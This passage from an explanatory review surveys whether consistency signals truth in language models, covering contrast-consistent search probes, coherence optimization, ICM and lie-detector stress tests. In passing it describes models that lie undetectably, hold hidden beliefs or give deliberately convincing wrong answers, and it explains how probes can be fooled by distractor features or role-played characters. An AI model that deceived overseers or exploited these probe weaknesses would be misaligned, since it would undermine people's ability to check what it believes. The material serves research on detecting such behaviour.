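Yuan and colleagues argue that the solution is to look at the reasons behind the forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest coherent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this correction makes the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. The numbers alone don't show which forecast to trust, but the evidence behind them might.

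They therefore trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for about seven related questions and revise each forecast. They tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench and compared it with simpler methods and with versions that each lacked one component. The last column covers groups of forecasts that should add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in inconsistency |
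|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |
| Average ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Trained model, with no penalty for inconsistency in training | −9.7% | −52% |
| Trained model, with ten forecasts of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% |

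Removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy but barely affected consistency. Removing the penalty for inconsistency made the answers much less consistent but did not significantly change accuracy. The model did almost as well when it saw no related questions. The gain in accuracy therefore seems to come mostly from reconsidering the evidence, and the gain in consistency seems largely separate. GPT-5.1's own attempt removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate.

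### The argument from coherence to truth

We still have good reason to treat consistency as evidence of truth, because true answers are always consistent with each other and independent mistakes usually aren't. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and its errors on a claim and on the claim's negation are independent. Both answers are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so they are consistent 68% of the time. When they are consistent, both are right 94% of the time (64/68).

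This argument fails if the errors have a common cause. If the model gets the negation wrong whenever it gets the claim wrong, its answers are always consistent, but they are still right only 80% of the time. Passing the check is then no evidence that the answers are true. Common causes are likely in language models, because a single misconception, such as Entailer's about river deltas, can affect many answers.

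In the extreme case, the answers are consistent with each other but false. Dragonevskiy gives the example of a flat-earther whose beliefs all fit together, so nobody could make a Dutch book against them. The theorem doesn't help here, because it guarantees an improvement only for incoherent credences. It also doesn't imply that coherent people are more accurate than incoherent ones. If A is true, coherent credences of 0.1 in A and 0.9 in not-A have a total penalty of 1.62, almost five times the 0.34 for the incoherent pair of 0.7 and 0.5.

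Dragonevskiy found almost no incoherence in Qwen2.5-7B when all the questions had the same format, but the model was also nearly certain of most of its answers, and a model that is certain of everything can satisfy many consistency checks without knowing much. SmolLM3-3B was more confident about real subjects than invented ones, as a model should be if its confidence reflects its knowledge. When Dragonevskiy trained a smaller Qwen model to be coherent, half the runs ended with credences that had little connection to the truth. In some of these runs the credences were all near 0.5, and in others they were extreme but mutually consistent.

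### Self-improvement as a search for coherence

Some methods nevertheless improve a model's accuracy without an answer key, by searching for answers that fit together. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why this works. It defines the "coherence" of a set of answers as their joint probability according to a model, which is different from whether they obey the laws of probability. The joint probability is the probability the model gives to one answer, multiplied by the probability it gives to a second answer given the first, and so on. The search repeatedly replaces one answer with a new one that the model generates after seeing all the others.

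The most probable combination of answers may not include the most probable answer to each question. In one of the paper's examples, someone has a 0.35 probability of putting mustard on burgers and a 0.35 probability of dipping fries in ketchup, but only a 0.175 probability of doing both. Mayonnaise has a probability of 0.3 for each food, and people who choose it for one always choose it for the other, so mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair, at 0.3.

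Qiu and colleagues argue that several existing methods carry out this search exactly or approximately. Wen and colleagues use a closely related method, internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that a model can predict from one another. Training a model on those labels has worked as well as training it on correct ones.

The link to truth is that the model's probabilities come from its training text, much of which is accurate. Qiu and colleagues consider a search that balances agreement with N known answers against the joint probability of all the answers. They prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the result satisfies

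accuracy ≥ 1 − √((4B + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

Here B measures, in bits, how improbable the complete set of true answers is under the model. Each extra bit halves their joint probability, so 10 bits means a probability of about one in a thousand. With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed accuracy is 77% if B is 10, but only 36% if B is 100. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the true answers are already fairly predictable under the model.

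It also requires known answers. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that the model's earlier training can take their place, so that searching for high joint probability alone would be enough. Their main theorem is that a worst-case bound of this kind is strongest when the model's probabilities are as close as possible to the real distribution of answers, which is a reason to use a pre-trained model. They acknowledge that a better lower bound doesn't imply better typical accuracy, and that they haven't compared the method with alternatives.

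Their experiments are small but encouraging. The search raised the average accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 24.9% to 35.6% on sets of 100 school maths problems, and from roughly 30% to 40% on problems outside those sets. Meta reports 44.4% for the same model with different prompts, so the search may have drawn out an ability the model already had. In another test, a very small model assessed GPT-5's solutions to groups of about five related maths problems. When it assessed the solutions separately, it gave higher probabilities to those GPT-5 had written to be wrong but convincing than to its honest ones. But within a group, the honest solutions did more to make one another predictable.

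In response to the coherent-fiction objection, Qiu and colleagues argue that most such fictions, including conspiracy theories, contradict the training text and so have a low joint probability. This is reasonable where the text is mostly right, but much weaker for widespread misconceptions and for questions that nobody has yet answered correctly. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the training signal is enough to single out one best set of beliefs.

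The search may also find a pattern unrelated to truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods that use no answer key, including one that repeatedly feeds a model's own labels back to it as examples. When they asked for the factual accuracy of statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. On maths problems, accuracy fell when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions. Combining several predictors, or adding easy questions with known answers, helped only partly. Labels for political leaning can be as predictable from one another as labels for truth, so a search for predictable labels does not inherently favour the true ones.

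## How does contrast-consistent search look for beliefs inside a model?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks in a model's activations for a signal that is high for one answer to a yes/no question and low for the opposite answer, as a signal that tracks truth would be. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* as a way to answer questions from a model's activations, without training on correct answers or using the model's outputs.

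### Why look past the answers?

Burns and colleagues argue that ordinary training can lead a model to give false answers even if its activations carry the true ones. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and a chatbot rewarded for keeping users engaged may learn to write compelling but false text. Human raters can't prevent this when they can't tell which answers are right. These problems come from what training rewards, so a more capable model could still have them. But keeping track of the truth is useful for many tasks, so the model may represent it anyway. A system trained to play Diplomacy, a board game that gives players reasons to lie to each other, might lie undetectably and still represent internally that it is lying.

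*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) reports a test with models trained to give wrong answers in some contexts. Probes on the middle layers, including ones trained without labels, still worked well in those contexts.

The probe that Gekhman and colleagues used also found correct answers that were missing from the model's outputs, but it learned from answers already labeled right or wrong. People can't provide those labels for questions they can't answer. CCS replaces the labels with the negation constraint that exactly one of "Yes" and "No" is right.

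### From questions to readings

The researcher first builds contrast pairs by completing a question such as "Are cats mammals?" once with "Yes" and once with "No", which gives one true text and one false text. Other opposite labels work too, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review. The researcher then runs the model on each text and records its activations at the last token, usually in the final layer.

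The two texts in a pair differ in their last word as well as in their truth. A probe could therefore look perfectly consistent just by detecting the last word and outputting 1 for every "Yes" text and 0 for every "No" text. To prevent this, CCS subtracts the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. If one activation is always 5 after "Yes" and −5 after "No", it becomes 0 in every text, and the probe can't use it. The subtraction removes only the part of the difference that is the same for every question.

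The probe turns the adjusted activations x into a reading between 0 and 1:

reading = σ(θ · x + b)

Here θ is a list of weights, one for each activation, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged. It starts with random weights for the probe and gradually adjusts them to lower a penalty called the loss. Burns and colleagues repeated the training ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

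### The two parts of the loss

If p is the reading for the "Yes" text and q is the reading for the "No" text, the loss for each pair is

loss = (p + q − 1)² + (the smaller of p and q)²

The first part, the consistency loss, is the same as Hess and Levine's quadratic measure of incoherence for a claim and its negation. The second part is the confidence loss. CCS averages the sum of the two over all the pairs.

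| p ("Yes") | q ("No") | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Both losses are needed because a probe could get a perfect score on the consistency loss alone by giving every text a reading of 0.5, and on the confidence loss alone by giving every text a reading of 0. The last row shows a probe that detects something both texts share, such as being about animals. Both readings are high, so the loss is large.

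To answer a question, CCS averages p and 1 − q, since both should represent the probability that the answer is "Yes". If p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the average is (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so CCS answers "Yes". The average is above 0.5 whenever p is larger than q, so readings of 0.3 and 0.2 also give "Yes", even though both are low. Treating 0.85 as a credence would be a mistake, because Burns and colleagues left calibrating these numbers to future work.

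The confidence loss does more than rule out readings of 0.5. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7b with each part of the loss alone, using five datasets on which the full method works well. Average accuracy was 87% to 100% with both parts, 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, and 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss. When they blocked the all-0.5 solution in other ways, probes with only the consistency loss still averaged 58% to 77%.

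They attribute this to directions in which the activations hardly vary. A probe that uses such a direction gives readings near 0.5 for everything, so p and q add up to about 1 without carrying any information. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in a good set of contrast pairs, truth is often one of them. Their probes also had no constant b, so once the averages were removed, the readings couldn't all be near 0. This is probably why the confidence loss worked so well alone. The consistency loss, which gives the method its name, added at most 6 points on any of the five datasets.

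### Which group is the true one?

CCS sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. If a probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No", reversing the sign of all its weights gives 0.1 and 0.9 without changing the loss, so the loss can't be used to tell whether a probe detects truth or falsehood.

Burns and colleagues avoided the problem in their evaluation by scoring both versions on the test questions and reporting the higher accuracy. The probe learned without labels, but choosing between the versions this way required the test labels. It also means that accuracy can't fall below 50%, since a probe that was right 30% of the time would count as 70% accurate. A probe that guesses at random would gain only a little, averaging about 52% on 400 questions.

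They also proposed a way to identify the true group without labels. Suppose CCS puts "a sparrow is a bird" and "a sparrow is a fish" in different groups. One of the claims must be false, so "a sparrow is a bird and a sparrow is a fish" is false too, and the group that contains this conjunction is the false group. Likewise, the claim that a sparrow is a bird or a fish must belong to the true group.

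This works only if the model represents the truth of conjunctions and the probe can read it. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised. But *CCS on compound sentences* describes about 500 evaluations, which suggest that Llama 2 70B probes trained on simple sentences are unlikely to work on compound ones.

A simpler solution would be to test both versions of the probe on a few questions with known answers and keep the one that does better. If the better version is right 71% of the time, using 25 questions would lead to the wrong choice only about 1% of the time. The method would no longer work without labels, but the questions can be easy ones.

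### The original experiments

Burns and colleagues used ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, entailment, story endings, common sense and reading comprehension. They took 1,000 examples from most of them and used about nine prompts per dataset. They trained on 60% of the examples without labels and tested on the rest. The table shows average accuracy in percent for five models. They also tested a sixth, T0, but left it out of the averages because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

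| Model | Direct answers | Calibrated direct answers | CCS | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS was 4 points more accurate than calibrated direct answers, which is about a quarter of the gap between those answers and a probe trained with labels. Most of that gain came from T5. Among the other four models, the average gain was less than 2 points, and CCS did worse than calibrated answers for RoBERTa. CCS was also less sensitive to wording. The standard deviation of its accuracy across prompts was 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated answers.

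Calibration corrects a model's general preference for one label. Burns and colleagues moved the threshold between the two answers until the model gave each half the time, which suited their datasets because both labels were equally common. Calibration alone raised accuracy by 4.4 points, more than half of CCS's improvement over uncalibrated answers.

A more recent experiment shows why the calibrated answers are the fairer comparison. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small Qwen model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe trained with labels ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, so the model seemed to contain much more information about validity than its answers showed. But the model's scores for the "yes" and "no" tokens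 ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time, so most of this apparently hidden information was already in the token probabilities. Moving the threshold for a "yes" answer raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%.

### Misleading prompts

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS would keep working when a model's outputs became less reliable. They put a series of absurd answers before each question, including that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon and that telescopes work because the eye emits beams that reflect back into it. They expected a model that imitates its context to answer incorrectly, even if it internally represented the right answer.

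UnifiedQA's calibrated accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is the paper's clearest case of activations staying informative while the answers got worse.

But this is weaker evidence about deliberate falsehood. The results were similar when the added answers were correct, so the strange prefix may have just confused the model. Most of the other models were hardly affected, and DeBERTa's accuracy fell more with CCS (3.1 points) than with direct answers (0.8 points). The figures above for UnifiedQA come from its encoder, which processes the input. In its decoder, which produces the answer, CCS's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the accuracy of direct answers.

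### What the results seemed to show

Burns and colleagues concluded that models may have a general representation of truth, and that CCS may approximately find it. Their main evidence was that a probe trained on one task often worked on others. After training on Amazon product reviews, where the labels are "positive" and "negative", CCS averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly better than when trained on each dataset separately. A probe that had learned only to recognise favourable reviews would probably not do this. The researchers still had to subtract new averages for each dataset, so the probe needed a batch of unlabelled examples from the new task.

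The researchers also tested CCS when the model's outputs carried little information. They used a version of DeBERTa trained only to fill in missing words, gave it reviews with no words missing, and put the label in the middle of the text instead of at the end. CCS was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for a method based on the model's outputs, so CCS was recovering more than the outputs contained.

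If CCS extended to more capable models, people could use it to check answers they couldn't verify themselves. But Burns and colleagues didn't test models that were actively lying, and they note that CCS can work only if a model evaluates whether its input is true. High accuracy also doesn't establish that the signal CCS finds is truth. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* proves that arbitrary features can satisfy the same consistency requirement.

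Later results have been uneven. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS on Llama-2-7b from 30 random starting points. Average accuracy was 99% for statements about which country a city is in, but only 54% for RTE, an entailment dataset. On another entailment dataset, SNLI, it averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so the starting point made a large difference. Wen and colleagues found that CCS reached only 63% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 91% for their own label-free method.

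In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3. In 70 runs, the probe classified at least 90% of basic factual questions correctly. They then put the questions after long scripted conversations, such as one in which the model talks about chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The same probes often did worse than chance, even on basic facts unrelated to the conversation. Gemma itself still answered 95% of those questions correctly. This is the reverse of the UnifiedQA result, where the context made the model's answers less accurate but not the probe's.

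## Does passing consistency tests single out what the model believes?

Passing consistency tests does not single out what the model believes. A probe can pass the negation test perfectly by detecting almost anything that splits the questions into two groups. More constraints rule out arbitrary features, but not the beliefs of a character the model is imitating, because those beliefs can also be consistent with each other.

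### Any yes/no feature can pass

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe to give opposite readings to opposite answers. The first is that any feature that each question either has or lacks gives a probe with the lowest possible loss, even if the feature is unrelated to truth.

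Suppose the feature is whether a question begins with "Is". For questions that do, the probe reads 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text. For all other questions, it does the reverse. Its answers would then be that a sparrow is a bird, that a sparrow is a fish, and that a sparrow doesn't have feet.

To prove the theorem, let h be 1 if a question has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Set the reading for the "Yes" text to h and the reading for the "No" text to 1 − h. Then

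loss = (h + (1 − h) − 1)² + (the smaller of h and 1 − h)² = 0 + 0

The second part is 0 because either h or 1 − h is always 0. Neither part can be negative, so no probe can do better. The average that CCS uses to answer each question is then h, so the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the question has the feature. Ten questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, and every one of them can reach a loss of 0. (A real probe's readings never quite reach 0 or 1, but they can get very close.)

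The second theorem covers readings between 0 and 1. Starting from any probe, one can construct another with the same loss that gives any chosen set of answers. Subtracting both readings from 1 reverses an answer. For example, readings of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No". The sums before and after, 1.1 and 0.9, are equally far from 1.

The second theorem needs a small correction to the confidence loss, which originally rewards readings near 0 but not readings near 1. For example, for a probe that gives every text the same reading, the original loss is lowest at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues made the loss symmetrical, so that reversing an answer doesn't change the loss.

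The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. A linear probe can detect a feature only if the activations encode it in a usable form, and encoding which questions begin with "Is" may be of little use to a model. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy the consistency requirement. The theorems show that the loss itself gives no reason to expect this, so the argument depends on which features are prominent in real activations.

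### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews, which CCS normally sorts well into positive and negative. They added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to the end of the rest. They trained 50 probes, which differed only in their starting weights, on activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes' accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, and many instead separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews with 100% accuracy. A probe trained with labels could still detect the sentiment, so the activations still contained that information.

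It may seem odd that the added word could matter, since both texts in a contrast pair end with the same one. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain that a model may also represent combinations of features, such as the label "positive" together with "Banana". CCS subtracts the average for each label, but that average covers both words. Suppose one activation takes these values:

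| End of the text | Activation | Average for that label | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive, Banana | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| positive, Shed | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| negative, Banana | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| negative, Shed | −1 | −2 | 1 |

After the subtraction, the two texts in every pair have opposite values, as CCS requires. A probe that uses this activation will classify every "Banana" review as positive and every "Shed" review as negative.

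In a more realistic test, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave a randomly chosen opinion of the review as hers. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have been detecting whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the label at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

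The next experiment avoided that problem by never stating Alice's answer to the test question, which was to identify the topic of a text. In the examples before the question, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, which she refused to give as the topic because she opposed capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer she would have given on texts about companies, but did well on other topics. However, two other unsupervised methods still answered correctly, and Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect in three other models. The evidence that CCS picks up an unstated opinion is therefore much weaker than the evidence that an added word can interfere with it.

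### How much does the consistency requirement contribute?

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of data varies most. To use it on contrast pairs, a researcher subtracts the "No" activations from the "Yes" activations and sorts the questions by where each difference falls along that direction. The calculation doesn't use any rules of probability. Even so, PCA was 97 to 98% as effective as CCS in Burns and colleagues' experiments, according to an estimate that Farquhar and colleagues cite. The two methods also agreed on more questions than independent methods with the same accuracies would.

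Laurito and colleagues explain the similarity with a short calculation. Let X and Y be the positions of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction, measured after subtracting the averages. The variance of the difference is then

variance of (X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY)

where E means the average over all questions. The first two terms are large when the positions are far from 0, which the confidence loss rewards. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, which the consistency loss rewards. A direction that varies a lot between the two texts will therefore tend to do well on both parts of the CCS loss, whatever it represents.

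In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested whether probes would work on simple negations. They trained probes on LLaMA 30B with statements labelled true or false, then tested them on a topic that wasn't in the training data. They also tried adding affirmative statements from that topic, and negated statements from another topic, to the training data.

| Topic | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after the extra training |
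|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

(The ranges cover three layers of the model.)

The probes did worse than guessing on negated scientific facts, and they seem to have partly ignored the word "not". A probe that ignored it completely would get about 18% right, because it would be wrong about the negation whenever it had been right about the original statement. An auditor could have found the problem without an answer key by checking whether each probe gave opposite readings to a statement and its negation.

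CCS trains a probe to pass that check, but a probe can pass it without being accurate. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS on pairs such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the loss was only 0.003 to 0.013, yet accuracy was 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect the word "not", giving affirmative statements an average reading of at least 0.97 and negated ones an average of at most 0.04. Subtracting each group's average activation should have prevented this, but the reported probes were small neural networks, which can use patterns that the subtraction leaves in place. The other versions Levinstein and Herrmann tried were no more accurate.

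### Would more constraints help?

A natural reply is that negation is only one rule, and that features such as "Banana" would fail a more demanding test. For two unrelated claims and the claim that both are true, only four of the eight possible labelings are consistent, as in the weather example:

| "The Earth is round" | "People have walked on the Moon" | Both | Who might believe this |
|---|---|---|---|
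| True | True | True | Someone who is right about both |
| True | False | False | Someone who thinks the landings were staged |
| False | True | False | A flat-earther who accepts the landings |
| False | False | False | A flat-earther who thinks the landings were staged |

A feature that labels the three claims at random has a one in two chance of passing. Its chance of passing all of 20 separate groups like this one is about one in a million, so testing more groups excludes almost all random features.

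However, consistency tests can't reduce the four consistent labelings to one. An auditor could add "the Earth is round or people have walked on the Moon" and any number of other combinations, but each row already determines whether those are true. Ten unrelated claims have 1,024 consistent labelings, and only one of them is correct. To rule out more labelings, the auditor has to add facts about the world, such as that photographs from the Moon show a round Earth. These facts exclude some false views, but the auditor may not have such facts for harder questions.

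Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is a serious problem for language models in particular. A model can better predict text from the internet if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. Each of these sets of beliefs may be roughly consistent, so a probe could pass every test by finding one of them instead of the model's own.

Levinstein and Herrmann make a related argument about properties such as being "believed by most people". If a majority always favours one answer, this property passes the negation test, but it can still fail the test for "both". Suppose one person accepts both claims in the table, another accepts only the first, and a third accepts only the second. Each claim has majority support, but most of the three reject the claim that both are true. A richer test would therefore catch a probe that labelled claims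 by majority opinion.

It would not catch a probe that gave the *share* of people who accept each claim. In this example, the shares are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are coherent credences. If each person's beliefs are consistent, the shares are always coherent, because each share is the probability that a randomly chosen person accepts the claim. So a probe could satisfy every law of probability and still be measuring public opinion.

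Burns has replied that a model probably contains only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which represents the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because models can represent a great many features. Even a short list could be hard to narrow down. Questions with known answers would exclude the flat-earther, but they wouldn't separate what the model believes from what it expects a well-informed person to believe. Those two differ mainly on questions people can't answer, which are the ones the method is meant for.

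### Training probes on many linked claims

Hess and Levine propose extending CCS by training a separate probe on each of several layers and giving every probe several wordings of each claim. The loss would be the distance from the full set of readings to the nearest coherent set. For example, the readings for the claims that tomorrow will be warm, that it will be rainy, and that it will be both would have to satisfy all the rules linking the three claims and agree across layers and wordings.

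They suggest that a model's beliefs, where it has any, come from many internal heuristics that sometimes conflict, and that each probe represents one of them. If the distance is close to 0, the heuristics mostly agree, and one might say the model has beliefs about these claims. If the distance is large, the model may have no beliefs about them, or the probes may have found the wrong heuristics.

This would exclude random words and features that depend on one particular wording. But a character's beliefs can also hold across wordings and show up in several layers. A distance near 0 would therefore be good evidence that the probes had found a coherent view, but not that the view was the model's own.

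The proposal also needs something to stop the probes from giving uninformative readings near 0.5, which makes credences harder to measure. CCS has the same difficulty. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that changing a probe's readings from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers its loss, however unsure the model is. Hess and Levine find a similar bias in their logarithmic measure of distance. If random noise affects the probes, the expected incoherence is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so a claim with a credence of 0.5 adds almost three times as much to the loss as one with a credence of 0.9. Training would then favour probes that make the model look more certain than it is.

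### Can a probe tell the model from a character?

Recent experiments suggest that a probe can single out what a model believes, at least for well-known facts and when it has labels to learn from. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a *Star Trek* citizen. They used only questions that each model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant and incorrectly in character.

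They then tested probes from earlier work, all linear and none trained with CCS. They measured how often each probe ranked a true answer above a false one, where 50% is chance. When the true answers came from the ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, most probes scored between 86% and 94% on Llama 3.3 70B. But a probe could score this well by detecting the instruction to play a character. When the researchers put both answers after that instruction, one probe's score fell from 86% to 44% and another's from 90% to 33%. Two others hardly changed, at about 89% and 90%.

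Many of the earlier probes tracked whether the model was following instructions. In one test, the researchers asked for an answer in square brackets, then gave the correct answer in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. All but one of the earlier probes preferred the wrong answer more than half the time. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore trained a new probe partly on questions where the model was told to answer incorrectly, labelling answers by whether they were factually correct. The new probe scored 98% when both answers followed the instruction to play a character.

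These models' activations therefore seem to contain a signal that tracks the facts even while the model plays a flat-earther. This counts against the strongest version of the character argument, in which nothing would distinguish the model's usual view from a role. The signal doesn't solve the problem for CCS, because the researchers needed labels to find it, and a flat-earther's beliefs satisfy the consistency loss equally well. The facts were also all ones that people already know. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) reports that activation-based detectors did much worse on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

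### Removing distractions first

Laurito and colleagues respond with cluster normalization, which removes prominent features before searching for truth. They average the activations of the two texts in each pair, which cancels most of the difference between a true text and a false one but keeps whatever the texts share, such as the word "Banana". They then group similar averages into clusters and, within each cluster, subtract a separate average for each label.

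In the earlier example, the "positive" texts that end in "Banana" all have an activation of 3. Subtracting their own average leaves 0, and the same happens in the other three rows, so a probe can no longer use the added word. If activations were also 0.5 higher for true texts and 0.5 lower for false texts, that difference would remain after the subtraction.

The table shows accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B.

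| Distraction | Method | Standard normalization | Cluster normalization | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Cluster normalization made no real difference when the prompt changed how the model approached the question. On a set of true and false claims that included common misconceptions, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had instructions to research each claim carefully. With cluster normalization, the figures were 65% and 76%. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

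### Searching for labels that predict each other

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), from Wen and colleagues, adds a second criterion to consistency. It searches for a set of labels with a high score:

score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The log probabilities come from a pre-trained model with the other labelled examples in its context. The number α sets the weight of these log probabilities relative to contradictions.

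In one example, the model has to label four claims as true or false: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The consistency rule requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true. Four sets of labels satisfy this rule, so the choice among them depends on the model's own probabilities. The model gives the highest probability to the set in which honesty and correct code are the more harmless options, and each of these two labels makes the other easier to predict.

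The search starts by giving random labels to a few examples, typically eight. At each step, it picks an example and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labels. If this creates a contradiction, the search tries the consistent alternatives for the conflicting pair and keeps the best one. It accepts the result if the score rises. To help it escape poor early choices, it also sometimes accepts a lower score, but is less likely to do so as it continues.

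Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the labels and measured their accuracy on new questions.

| Task | ICM labels | Comparison labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers' labels) | 53.0% |

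They also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses and train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety, and worse on maths and coding.

The TruthfulQA result is directly relevant to the character problem. Common misconceptions are a competing set of beliefs that a model could easily predict, yet the labels mostly matched the truth. But TruthfulQA is a public test, so the answers may have been in the model's training data. Wen and colleagues couldn't check this for Llama, though training on the answers is much less likely to explain the Claude result.

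Consistency seems to have contributed less than mutual predictability. Without the consistency rule, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately, but on the comparisons of responses, the search almost always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of the method's success, and that consistency mainly prevents such uniform labeling.

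Relying on predictability also limits what ICM can find. When the better of two poems was defined as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing, because the model had no basis for predicting that preference. Predictability can also lead the search to false answers, since a flat-earther's answers predict one another too.

### Tests with more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and 70B to test whether such methods still work on data that resembles the cases where people would need them. They compared CCS, PCA and several ways of prompting a model without labels. One of the prompting methods reuses the model's own labels as examples, and it served as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. They also tested probes trained on number comparisons, an easy task with known answers.

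The first problem was that other features, such as political leaning, can be more prominent than truth. On maths problems, mentioning that a professor had reached one of the two answers, chosen at random, lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation in one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Toxicity was another such feature. When the researchers asked which online comments were sexually explicit, nearly every method's labels matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

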